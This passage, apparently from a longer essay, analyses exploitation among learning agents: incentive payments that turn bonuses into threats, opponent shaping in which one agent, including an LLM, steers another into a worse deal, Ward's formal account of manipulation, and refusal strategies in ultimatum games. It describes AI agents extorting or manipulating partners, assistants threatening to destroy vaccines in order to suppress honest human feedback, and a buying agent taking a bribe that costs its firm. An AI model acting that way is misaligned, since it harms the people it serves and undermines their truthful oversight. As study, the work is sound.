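Robert Goodin defines exploitation as playing for advantage in situations where that is inappropriate, in breach of a duty to protect the vulnerable. The source of the vulnerability doesn't matter, so Goodin's account, unlike Steiner's, doesn't require an earlier injustice. A LIO recipient is vulnerable because it can't refuse payments and is slow to unlearn what it learned from them.

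It does need a way to tell when playing for advantage is inappropriate. The encyclopedia notes that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in an opponent's defence, and a learner in a zero-sum game is in much the same position. Outside games, too, one party's vulnerability isn't enough to make a deal exploitative. Zwolinski imagines a contractor who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The contractor profits from the owner's misfortune without exploiting the owner.

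Sometimes the weaker side is responsible for its weakness, as when a firm carelessly releases an agent that learns from every payment and hardly explores. The encyclopedia has a comparable case, in which someone jumps into the sea on purpose, regrets it and asks for rescue. A rescuer may be allowed to charge this person more than someone who fell in, but many people think fairness still limits the price. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti separates what people are responsible for from how much they should lose because of it. By this reasoning, a giver might be entitled to cheap work from the careless firm's agent, but not to endless unpaid work.

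### When a bonus becomes a threat

Nozick distinguished offers from threats by comparing a proposal with the normal or expected course of events. In one of his examples, a dealer who usually sells drugs to an addict for money says that today the addict can have them only by beating someone up. This is a threat because the addict could otherwise have bought the drugs, though the same proposal from a stranger would be an offer.

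A giver can turn a bonus into a threat in the same way. Suppose a lever agent has received 2 per pull for hundreds of episodes, at a cost of 1. The giver then makes the payment conditional on an extra chore that costs 0.5. The agent would net 0.5, which is better than never having dealt with the giver but worse than the 1 it had come to expect. If regular payment is the normal course of events, the giver is threatening to withdraw it to get more work. The giver may be free to stop paying altogether and still act badly by making this threat.

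The learner's update can't distinguish the two. As in the formula of Yang and colleagues, the push towards pulling depends only on the difference between the payments for pulling and for staying put:

| Scheme | Payment for pulling | Payment for staying put | Push towards pulling | Agent's return if it pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 2 | 0 | 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 1 | −1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0 |
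| Fine | 0 | −2 | 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 | −1 |

LIO agents can't impose fines, but they can still threaten to make an agent worse off if it refuses. Suppose a giver has long paid 2 whatever the recipient does, and then starts paying only if the recipient pulls the lever. No payment is negative, but staying put now leaves the recipient 2 worse off than before. Its best option is to pull the lever for a net 1, which is less than the 2 it used to get by staying put.

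### Manipulation and deception

Ward formally defines manipulation using multi-agent influence diagrams, which are graphs of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what depends on what. An agent has an influence incentive over a variable if, in equilibrium, the variable would have been different had the agent played a non-optimal policy, whichever optimal responses the others chose. When the variable is another player's action, this is a manipulation incentive if the influence lowers that player's utility and a cooperation incentive if it raises it.

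The conference version of this work, by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), illustrates manipulation by threat. Two teams, each with a human and an AI assistant, want vaccines of two types. A team's reward is *θN*₁ + (1 − *θ*)*N*₂, where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of each type and *θ* is the human's preference for the first. The assistants must learn *θ* from what the humans tell them, and can then make 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. If one assistant can commit to destroying all the vaccines, the human on the other team does best to give in and withhold truthful feedback.

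Ward and colleagues propose having the assistants assume that the humans' preferences differ by no more than 1/18. Making 90 of the first type beats making 50 of each only if 90*θ* is more than 50, so *θ* must exceed 5/9, which is 1/18 above an even preference. If two humans this similar prefer different types, both do better with 50 of each. The assistant then gains more from hearing the other human's honest answer than from suppressing it. In a comment on Ward's summary, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah calls this a temporary solution at best, because an assistant that has learned what it needs can go back to manipulating. The assumption would help even less with LIO, whose givers already receive their own rewards and don't need to learn them from the recipient.

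Ward's definition classifies influence by its result, although it sounds like a definition of a process. If the payment leaves the lever agent 0.1 better off, the giver has a cooperation incentive, no matter how it got the agent to pull the lever. The definition also assumes equilibrium, where an agent that can decline a payment won't accept one that leaves it worse off. A threat can still manipulate such an agent, but an ordinary offer can't. The trained lever agent that pulls without pay isn't in equilibrium, because it would do better to stop, so the definition doesn't strictly cover the case that worried Chelărescu.

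In Chelărescu's account, a giver deceives others by hiding its true intentions or by deliberately convincing them that a worse strategy is in their interest. This describes a partner that pretends to cooperate so that it can win trust and betray it later. The account is harder to apply to LIO, whose payments are real rewards. A recipient may learn as if the payments will continue, but the giver has made no claim about the future and has told it nothing false.

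Chelărescu also suggests thinking of deception as establishing cooperation that is worse for the population as a whole. This fits the agent in Harvest that pays others to explore less, if that agent then depletes the apples, but it doesn't fit the Escape Room, where the pair's total reward is 9 whether or not the lever agent receives anything.

### What shapers do to learners

In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment where a LIO agent defected and paid an ordinary learner to cooperate, Yang and colleagues reported a combined reward close to −3. This figure excludes the payments, which could be up to 3 and were not deducted from the giver's reward. With a payment of 3, the learner would have finished at 0, better than under mutual cooperation. The result shows that a shaper can get its partner to take the role that earns less before payments, but it does not show that the partner ended up worse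 off.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) found a clearer disadvantage for the learner, in a setting without payments. Its method, M-FOS, treats each episode as one move in a larger game. After each episode, the other agent updates its policy, and M-FOS chooses its own policy for the next episode. M-FOS maximises its total return over 100 of these updates, so it can accept a low return in one episode if that makes its partner more useful later. Unlike the basic version of LIO, it doesn't need to know how its partner learns.

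Against an ordinary learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round and the learner averaged −2.14, slightly worse than the −2 of mutual defection. M-FOS began with something like tit-for-tat and then came close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategies without being programmed to. The learner's low score suggests that M-FOS didn't keep to one such strategy, because a player facing a fixed extortion strategy never averages less than −2. When two M-FOS agents trained together, they learned to cooperate.

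*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested shaping between language models. Both players were copies of a small Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters. The learner saw the previous round and updated its weights after every 20-round game. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five games, so it could learn how its play changed the learner from one game to the next. The agents couldn't pay each other or talk, and each move was a single letter.

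They used five games. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In Chicken, if one player goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1, but both lose 5 if neither swerves. In Stag Hunt, both get 4 if they hunt a stag together, but a player that hunts the stag alone gets nothing. The fifth game was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The table gives average scores per round.

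| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector got 4 and its partner got 0. The learner ended up 0.9 below what two ordinary learners earned, so it fails the return test. If the learner had received at least 1, the shaper could have earned no more than about 3.67. The shaper earned more by sharply reducing its cooperation, holding it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and then slowly withdrawing most of what remained. Learners that started out less cooperative needed more encouragement first, but they finished with no more than 0.07.

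The extra information wasn't enough to produce this result. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a count of past outcomes within each game, both players still ended in mutual defection.

The learner had no more say in Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet it gained 2.66 per round and seems to have no grounds for complaint. This suggests that shaping isn't wrong in itself, at least for agents whose only stake is their return. But shaping does remove a safeguard. When an agent can weigh and decline an offer, its acceptance is some evidence that the deal benefits it, whereas a shaped learner may cooperate whether it gains or loses.

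How much the learner earns therefore depends heavily on the shaper's objective. In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner's payoffs were unchanged, but it earned 2.86 instead of 0.10 because the shaper now did best under mutual cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. In equilibrium, the shaper would then cooperate while its partner defected, so in the original game the shaper would earn 0 and its partner would earn 4.

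## Should an agent refuse a payment that would leave it better off?

A learner that another agent is shaping never gets an offer to consider, but an agent that can refuse payments has to decide which ones to refuse. Suppose the door agent in the original Escape Room offers the lever agent 3 to pull the lever. Under most of the bargaining rules, the fair payment is 5.5, which leaves each agent with 4.5. Accepting 3 leaves the lever agent with 2 and the door agent with 7, while refusing leaves both with 0.

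By that standard the offer is unfair, but that doesn't mean the lever agent should decline it. The hiker in the desert should buy the $1,000 bottle of water, however badly the seller is behaving. An agent can also have good reason to decline a fair offer, such as a better offer from someone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wertheimer separated the moral weight of exploitation (how wrong it is) from its moral force (the reasons for action it gives the parties or society). The debate over the non-worseness claim is mainly about weight. Whether the lever agent should take the 3 is a question about force, and a self-interested agent can ask it without caring about morality.

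### Take it or leave it

Economists study this choice with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing.

If the two play once and never meet again, the argument for accepting any gain is that something is better than nothing. A proposer who expects the responder to reason this way offers the smallest amount possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* (2016) connects this reasoning with causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by its effects. Once the proposer has offered $1 out of $10, rejecting it can't bring about a better offer.

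People sometimes refuse money that would leave them better off. In ultimatum games, a responder who rejects the proposer's offer leaves both players with nothing. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that, on average, proposers offered 40.4% of the money and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Averages varied a lot between studies. The average offer was 26% among 21 participants in Peru who had $160 to divide, and 51% among 11 participants in Japan who had $50. Responders rejected fewer offers when more money was at stake. But the median sum was only $10, so most of this evidence concerns refusals that cost a few dollars.

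How often people refuse depends heavily on the offer. Yudkowsky cites these acceptance rates for a division of $10:

| Offer | Responders who accept | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

A proposer who cares only about money therefore does best by offering half. This makes it hard to tell whether generous proposers are fair-minded or prudent, and *Social preferences across different populations* points out that fear of rejection could explain the substantial offers in these experiments. Responders benefit in either case, because their readiness to refuse gets them good offers even from selfish proposers.

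But this benefit goes to responders as a group. Someone who rejects $2 from a stranger loses $2, and any improvement in the stranger's behaviour helps the next responder. So the argument for accepting still holds in a single anonymous encounter, and the experiments show only that many people don't follow it.

### Refusal as a policy

The argument changes if the giver can anticipate how the recipient will respond. A recipient that accepts any gain will then be offered barely any gain, so it has to consider how its policy for accepting offers affects the offers it gets, as well as what each offer is worth.

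Yudkowsky illustrates this in an earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Each would therefore total 12 if both always cooperated and 8 if both always defected. One program will cooperate in three rounds if it may defect in the fourth while the other cooperates. This would give it 14 and its partner 9, which is 1 more than the partner would get from mutual defection. Yudkowsky thinks the partner should refuse, because otherwise every program that can read its code will propose 14 and 9, and none will propose 12 each.

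Causal decision theory can support a policy of refusing low offers if the agent adopts it before meeting anyone and can't abandon it later. It can also support refusal in a long relationship, where turning down one offer may cause a better one later. Yudkowsky favours what he calls logical decision theory, in which an agent takes into account that others may have predicted its reasoning. The two theories give different answers when the agent already has a low offer and will never meet the giver again. Under logical decision theory, the agent should still refuse if a good predictor would have offered more to an agent that refuses low offers.

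Refusing every payment below the fair amount would be a poor policy, though. If one agent thinks $5 is fair and the other thinks $4.99 is, both get nothing because they disagree by a cent. It is also unclear how much an agent should demand. If the giver accepts any gain, a lever agent could refuse every payment below 9 and receive 9.

### Refusing just often enough

Yudkowsky's solution is to accept fair offers always and unfair ones only sometimes, with a probability low enough that the giver gains nothing by underpaying. For a division of $10 in which $5 is fair, he suggests accepting an offer of *q* dollars with probability

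(5/(10 − *q*))^1.01.

With an exponent of 1, a proposer who underpays would gain as much on average as one who offers $5. Raising the exponent to 1.01 makes underpaying slightly worse. The responder then accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time, so the proposer gets just under $5 on average.

In the Escape Room, the giver nets 4.5 at the fair payment and 10 − *x* at a payment of *x*. To keep the giver from gaining by underpaying, the recipient has to accept a low offer of *x* with a probability just under 4.5/(10 − *x*). For an offer of 3, this is 4.5/7, or about 64%, which lowers the giver's average return from 7 to just under the 4.5 it would get for certain by paying fairly.

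| Payment offered | Recipient's return if it accepts | Giver's return if it accepts | Highest acceptance rate | Recipient's average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 100% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 90% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 75% | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 64% | 1.29 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 56% | 0.56 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 51% | 0.05 |

This protection substantially reduces both agents' payoffs when the offer is 3. The recipient gets 1.29 on average when it could have had 2, and the giver loses 2.5 on average. Together they lose about 3.2 of the 9 they could have shared. The recipient recovers its loss only if its policy leads to better offers.

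The rule also limits what a recipient can demand. If the lever agent insists on 9, it would net 8, so the door agent can accept with probability just under 4.5/8, or 56%. The lever agent then averages just under 4.5 and would have done at least as well by asking for 5.5.

All this assumes a shared idea of the fair payment, and Yudkowsky says nobody has derived such a standard from the basic principles of rational choice. An agent can use the rule to defend its view of fairness, but not to show that the view is right.

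### What happens when people resist

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can refuse an unequal deal by cooperating less. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 volunteers play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what they were playing against. Half faced one of two extortionate programs of the kind Press and Dyson discovered, and half faced one of two generous programs, designed not to finish ahead of their partner. Against all four programs, a volunteer who wanted the most money should have cooperated in every round.

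The volunteers cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs but in 34.2% with the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those who faced extortion didn't cooperate at all, compared with one person in 30 among those who faced generous programs. Against the harsher extortioner, cooperating 10% less cost a volunteer about €0.011 per round and the program €0.029. The extortioners beat every individual opponent on average, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners did.

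This resistance didn't help the volunteers, because the programs couldn't change their strategies. According to the Max Planck Society's *Extortioners are only temporarily successful*, such punishment would probably make a real extortioner give in.

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, the volunteers who gave in to extortion faced the same harsher extortioner, but they knew it was a computer and had 500 rounds to learn. Their cooperation rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Volunteers who didn't know they were playing a computer kept resisting, and against them a generous program earned more than the extortioner even over 500 rounds.

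People seem to stop resisting once they realise that resistance can't change the other side, which would be sensible. But they may instead care less about being treated fairly by a machine, in which case they would also give in to a program that could have learned to treat them better.

Human extortioners don't always back down. In the experiment in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, whichever player finished ahead received a bonus. The extortioners held out, and their partners gave in. A player who is paid for winning can accept a drop in both scores, as long as the other player's score stays lower.

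### Making extortion unprofitable

Press and Dyson considered an extortioner with a fixed strategy and a partner that adapts. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Xingru Chen and Feng Fu reverse the roles. They look for fixed strategies, which they call unbending, that make an adapting extortioner earn less the more it demands.

One example is a generous strategy that keeps its own shortfall below 3, the score for mutual cooperation, at twice the other player's shortfall. As before, X is the extortioner and Y its partner, and X's extortion factor is the multiple of Y's gain that it claims. Solving the two players' conditions together gives these average scores, with the same payoffs as in the earlier extortion example:

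| X's extortion factor | X, if Y always cooperates | Y, if it always cooperates | X, if Y is unbending | Y, if it is unbending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

If Y always cooperates, X earns more by demanding more. If Y is unbending, X does best with a factor close to 1, the value at which the two scores are equal. Against a factor of 3, an unbending Y gets 1.4 instead of the 1.91 it could have had, and it gains only if X responds by lowering the factor. As under Yudkowsky's rule, Y accepts a lower score so that the other side can't profit from an unfair demand.

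Refusing works on an extortioner that changes its strategy to raise its own score. It doesn't work on one that never changes, like the programs in the experiments, or one that wants to beat its partner more than it wants a high score. If both players adapt, the outcome depends partly on how fast each one adapts. Chen and Fu found that unbending players could still bring about fairness and cooperation, even when they learned quickly, as long as they stayed partly unbending. A partner that pursues only its own score has no reason to stay unbending, because cooperating more raises that score in the short run.

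### When refusing achieves nothing

The case for refusal therefore holds only if the giver knows, or can find out, how the recipient responds, and is able and willing to pay more as a result.

A giver most commonly finds out through repetition. Milinski (2021), in *Extortion a prosocial strategy*, notes that disciplining a partner brings no later benefit in a one-shot ultimatum game but may do so in a repeated one. The longer the giver holds out, the longer the game must last for refusal to be worthwhile. If the lever agent refuses an offer of 3 outright, it loses 2 per episode. If the door agent holds out for ten episodes and then pays 5.5, the lever agent has lost 20 and gains 2.5 more per episode from then on, so it breaks even after another eight episodes. If only five episodes remained, it would have done better to accept 3 throughout.

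A giver that learns by trial and error may also miss a small penalty for low offers. With Yudkowsky's exponent, a door agent averages 4.48 if it offers 3 and 4.5 if it offers 5.5. A program that can read the recipient's code would detect this difference of 0.02, but a learner whose returns jump between 0 and 7 could take a very long time to detect it. Refusing more often would teach the learner faster but reduce both agents' returns further.

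Some givers can't pay more. Yang and colleagues capped LIO payments at 2, so a door agent that offers 2 is already at the limit. Refusing almost half of its offers because a fair payment would be 5.5 would only waste reward. People seem to take such limits into account. Yudkowsky cites evidence that they are far more likely to accept $2 out of $10 when they know that the rules don't let the proposer offer more. He applies the same reasoning to nature, since nobody should turn down the grain from a field because the yield is unfairly small.

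He does not extend this exception to a stubborn machine designed to make unfair demands. If agents gave in to such machines, people would have a reason to build them. The distinction is plausible, but a recipient may be unable to tell whether the giver's limit is genuine or strategic, and a giver that wants to pay little has a reason to pretend that it can't pay more.

Refusal also fails if the giver can get the same work elsewhere. In the earlier post, Yudkowsky warns that turning down part of a deal doesn't discourage anyone who can make up the difference elsewhere on the same terms. With two lever agents and one door agent, the door agent loses nothing if the first lever agent refuses 3 and the second accepts. The first gives up 2, and the door agent learns only to ask the second one first.

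### Honest disagreement

A low offer may be an honest mistake rather than an attempt to take advantage. The door agent may believe that its partner would have ended at −1 without a deal, in which case Nash's rule gives a payment of 5. A recipient that thinks 5.5 is fair accepts 5 about 90% of the time, and averages 3.6 while the giver averages 4.5. Both do worse than if they had agreed on either payment, but far better than if the recipient had refused outright. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes Yudkowsky, who gives the possibility of an honest mistake as a reason not to wipe out the other side's entire gain.

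A reply to Yudkowsky's post proposes a less wasteful way to handle such a disagreement, in which each side gets what the other thinks is fair for it. The recipient thinks the giver should get 4.5, and the giver thinks the recipient should get 4, so they would receive 8.5 between them and waste 0.5. Yudkowsky's lottery wastes 0.9, but it gives each side a reason to be reasonable. Under the reply's rule, each agent's return depends entirely on what the other thinks it deserves. An agent would lose nothing by lowering its estimate of the other's fair share, so even slight ill will could ruin the arrangement.

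A recipient that overestimates its fair share also loses out. If the lever agent believes that 7 is fair, it thinks the door agent deserves only 3, so it accepts a payment of 5.5 with a probability of 3/4.5, or 67%. It then averages 3 instead of the 4.5 it would get by always accepting. This discourages exaggeration but also punishes sincere mistakes, so an agent that is unsure what is fair should be slower to refuse.

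### Agents that can't afford to refuse

For the hiker in the desert, the rule leads to an absurd result. Suppose $5 is a fair price and the water costs the seller almost nothing. To make charging $1,000 no more profitable than charging $5, the hiker would have to accept the higher price with a probability just under 5/1,000. The hiker would refuse, and probably die, more than 99 times out of 100.

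Nobody would follow such a policy, and because sellers know this, it wouldn't deter them. Refusal works best for agents with little to lose, but these usually aren't the agents that receive the worst offers. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found that when one player had more power than the other, extortioners could force their partners to cooperate while cooperating less themselves.

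The philosopher Allen Wood warned that preventing exploitation may end up "consigning the vulnerable person to an even worse fate than being exploited". He was writing about interference by outsiders, but the warning also applies to advising a badly off agent to hold out for more. Wood proposed redistribution instead, which removes the need that made the bad offer attractive. If the lever agent received 1 for each episode it stayed put, it would lose 1 instead of 2 by refusing an offer of 3, so it could hold out longer. The allowance would also raise the fair payment under Nash's rule from 5.5 to 6.

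### Reasons beyond the agent's own return

An agent that accepts a low payment can make things worse for other recipients. If 99 of 100 lever agents follow Yudkowsky's rule with his exponent and one accepts anything, a door agent that offers 3 to one of them at random averages 0.99 × 4.48 + 0.01 × 7, or about 4.51. That is slightly more than the 4.5 it gets by paying fairly, so a single compliant agent makes the low offer worthwhile. Yudkowsky calls such agents doves and suggests that the others may need to respond more harshly because of them. This could help explain why human responders reject low offers much more often than his rule requires.

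Accepting the low payment is then a defection in a social dilemma among the recipients. Each does better by accepting an offer of 3, but all do worse if everyone accepts. A lever agent that cares about the others has a reason to refuse even if it will never meet this giver again and can't improve its own pay.

That reason is weaker if the compliant agent is also the neediest. Undercutting may be its only way to get any work, and the agents that would benefit from its refusal may be better off than it is. An agreement among recipients to hold out for more also works like an agreement among sellers to keep prices high. Holding out for 5.5 is easier to defend than holding out for 9, but only if one already accepts that 5.5 is fair.

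When a deal harms outsiders, an agent should refuse it at any price rather than hold out for a better offer. Even the non-worseness claim covers only deals that harm nobody else, so it doesn't justify the private payment that led a buying agent to overpay by $20 at its firm's expense. A larger bribe, or an equal split of the gains between the two agents, would not make the deal more acceptable to the firm. But a buying agent that pursues only its own return has no reason to refuse unless its designer penalises it for the firm's loss.

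## Can learning agents refuse bad payments and still cooperate?

A LIO recipient learns from every payment it receives, good or bad. Chelărescu tried to change this by giving LIO agents an extra action, "reject-reward", which they could choose alongside an ordinary move. An agent that chooses it discards all payments from others at that step, so they don't affect what it learns. The giver still bears the full cost of a rejected payment. Chelărescu hoped that givers would respond to rejections by paying at least the recipient's opportunity cost.

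The experiment used the modified Escape Room, where the lever agent had kept working after its pay stopped. With the reject action, exploitation fell to about zero, but only because cooperation collapsed and neither agent did anything for the other. Both agents stayed at the start and earned 0, the same as two independent learners.

The ability to reject payments would not have helped in Cleanup, because the harvester lost by paying too much and an agent can reject only the payments it receives.

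### Why the agents stopped cooperating

The lever agent began losing reward when its partner stopped paying. By then it had no payment to reject, and it still received −1 for each pull of the lever. To protect itself, it would have had to reject earlier payments, while they still made up for the −1, so that it never became so inclined to pull.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is badly suited to teaching agents to refuse bad payments. LIO payments are never negative, so within an episode, rejecting one can only lower the recipient's return. Any benefit would come many episodes later, once the giver had stopped paying, and the learner doesn't attribute that benefit to the rejection.

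Rejections also make it harder for the agents to reach a workable price. Suppose the recipient rejects a fraction *r* of payments at random. A payment of *x* per pull is then worth (1 − *r*)*x* to it on average, so *x* must exceed 1/(1 − *r*) to cover its cost of 1 per pull. The giver pays *x* either way and earns 1.1 at the door, so it gains only if *x* is below 1.1. Both can therefore gain only if *r* is below 1/11, or about 9%. A new recipient that rejects half of all payments while exploring would need more than 2, which is the most that LIO can pay. The giver also loses reward on rejected payments without changing the recipient's behaviour, so it has a reason to reduce its payments.

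Chelărescu did not test these explanations, but the second suggests that the choice of game mattered a lot. With the original door reward of 10, both agents could gain as long as the recipient rejected fewer than half of the payments.

### A recipient that looks ahead

Chelărescu proposes giving the recipient the kind of foresight that a LIO giver already has. Before accepting a payment, the recipient would work out how learning from it would change its own policy and how that change would affect its later return. A separate rejection function would learn from the result.

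How far ahead the recipient looks would matter a great deal. Take the simple learner from earlier, which pulls the lever half the time at a cost of 1 and receives 2 per pull. Accepting brings it 1 on average in the current episode and raises its probability of pulling to about 0.56, while rejecting lowers the probability to about 0.44. If the giver then stops paying, having accepted makes the recipient lose an extra 0.12 in the next episode, which is much less than the 1 it gained. But it needs about two further unpaid episodes to unlearn what it learned from the payment, and it loses about 1.06 in them. Accepting was therefore a slight mistake, which a recipient that looks only one update ahead would miss.

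Accepting the payment would not have been a mistake if the giver had kept paying, so the recipient also has to predict what the giver will do. Chelărescu links the proposal to research on theory of mind, the ability to model what others think and intend. A recipient with a poor model of the giver could still accept payments that lead to a loss, or turn down good ones.

### Simple learners that refuse low offers

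Much simpler agents do learn to refuse low offers when refusing soon changes the other side's behavior. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two Q-learning agents play the ultimatum game repeatedly. The proposer offers a low share of the money, half of it, or a high share. At the same time, the responder picks one of these three amounts as the least it will accept. Each agent sees what both chose in the previous round and learns only from its own payoffs.

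In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), agents mostly settled on equal splits if they learned slowly and gave future rewards a lot of weight. The share of fair play was about 85% when the low offer was 0.3 of the total. Agents that learned faster or gave future rewards less weight usually settled on the low offer.

Whether a responder gains by refusing a low offer depends on how much it values future rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, accepting 0.3 in every round is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. Refusing for one round and then receiving 0.5 in every later round is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and refusing is still better if the proposer takes four rounds to raise its offer to 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.5, accepting is worth 0.6 and refusing once is worth at most 0.5. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the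 reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) similarly explains that responders take an immediate loss because it forces proposers to raise their offers.

The calculation also explains why agents tolerate slight unfairness. At a discount factor of 0.9, even a single refusal stops being worthwhile once the low offer reaches 0.45. At that offer, Zheng and colleagues found that fair and low play were about equally common, whereas fair play was almost universal when the low offer was 0.1. In some runs, refusal failed because the proposer didn't raise its offer, and the responder went back to accepting the low one.

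Zhang and colleagues found that this success depends on what the proposer can see. They changed the game so that the proposer saw only its own previous offer and not the responder's minimum. When both agents cared only about their payoffs, fair play disappeared completely. The proposer could still learn from failed deals, but it could no longer respond directly to a change in the responder's minimum.

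Fair play returned when the responder also received a sufficiently large reward for equal outcomes, even though the proposer still pursued only money. But when both agents moderately valued equality, responders often lowered the minimum they would accept to 0.3, which lost them nothing because proposers were offering half anyway. If such a responder later met a proposer that cared only about money, the responder would start out willing to accept a bad deal.

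These learners have an easier problem than the lever agent. They choose among three options, they play up to 100 million rounds, and accepting an offer doesn't commit them to any work. The responder can also see that an offer is low and refuse it when it comes, while the lever agent has to refuse a good payment because of what may follow it.

### Limiting what an agent can lose

An agent that can't predict its partner can still limit how much it risks by cooperating. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) calls a strategy ε-safe if its expected return is never more than ε below what the agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with ε = 0 would always have to defect, since its partner could respond to any cooperation with defection. Cooperation therefore requires some risk, but the paper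 shows that this risk can be very small, because the agent can reinvest what it gains from cooperating.

In their version of the game, each player gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. A lone defector gets 1 and its partner gets 0. An agent can guarantee itself 0.25 by defecting, so cooperating with probability *p* puts 0.25*p* at risk. If its partner cooperates with the same probability, the agent expects 0.25 + 0.5*p*, a gain of twice what it risked. Its budget for risk therefore triples each round:

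| Round | Budget | Probability of cooperating | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 12% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 36% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 100% | 0.50 |

Against a partner that always defects, the agent loses 0.01 in the first round, which uses up its budget, so it defects from then on. If the partner cooperates for a while and then starts defecting, the agent can lose its gains but still ends no more than 0.01 below what it could have guaranteed itself. This limit holds however the partner misleads the agent, so the agent doesn't need to detect deception to be protected from the worst effects of it.

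Roman and colleagues built a training method called ARCTIC on this idea and tested it in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. Neither game has payments, but the budget would extend naturally to games with payments. A lever agent with a budget of 1 could risk one pull, and would keep pulling only while its pay covered its costs or it had earlier gains to draw on.

The weakness of this method is that earlier gains allow an agent to keep working at a loss. After 600 episodes with a net gain of 1 each, the lever agent would have a budget of about 600, so it could work unpaid for another 600 episodes without breaking the rule. The rule limits the loss over the whole relationship, but a giver could still take back nearly everything it had paid. A budget that counted only recent gains would stop the unpaid work sooner, but it would also make the agent quicker to give up on a partner that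 had made an honest mistake. Neither budget raises a low payment, because an agent that nets 0.1 per pull never goes into loss and so has no reason to stop.

### Contracts that any agent can veto

A recipient has less need to predict the giver if the giver can't change the terms. Christoffersen and colleagues use binding contracts that fix the terms before the game starts, and any agent can veto them. The contracts control only the transfers, so the agents can still act as they like.

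For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Christoffersen and colleagues use a contract that requires any agent that defects to pay the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The table shows one player's payoffs.

| Player's move | Partner's move | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | −1 | −1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | −1.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −3 | −1.5 |
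| Defect | Defect | −2 | −2 |

Under the contract, cooperating is better by 0.5 whatever the partner does. Any transfer above 1 would also make cooperating the better choice. Both players expect −1 if both accept and −2 if either refuses, so both accept. If they then cooperate, neither transfers any reward.

This contract divides the gains equally, but contracts can also include a payment on signing, so a self-interested proposer could do better by demanding 1 from its partner. The proposer would then get 0 and the partner −2, the same as the partner would get by refusing. In equilibrium, the partner can't hold out for a slightly better deal, because the proposer knows that accepting is at least as good for the partner as refusing.

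These contracts therefore prevent payments from being withdrawn, but they let the proposer take almost all of the surplus. To address this, Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers, though this may reduce the total return. They show that letting several agents make proposals instead can prevent the agents from reaching the best total return. An agent may act to improve what it would get if it refused another agent's later proposal, much like the agents that built threatening buttons to improve their bargaining positions.

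Another option is to toss a coin to choose the single proposer. In the original Escape Room, the proposer would net 9 and the other agent 0, so each would average 4.5. This is fair before the toss, but one agent still gets nothing from each deal, which matters if the agents meet only once.

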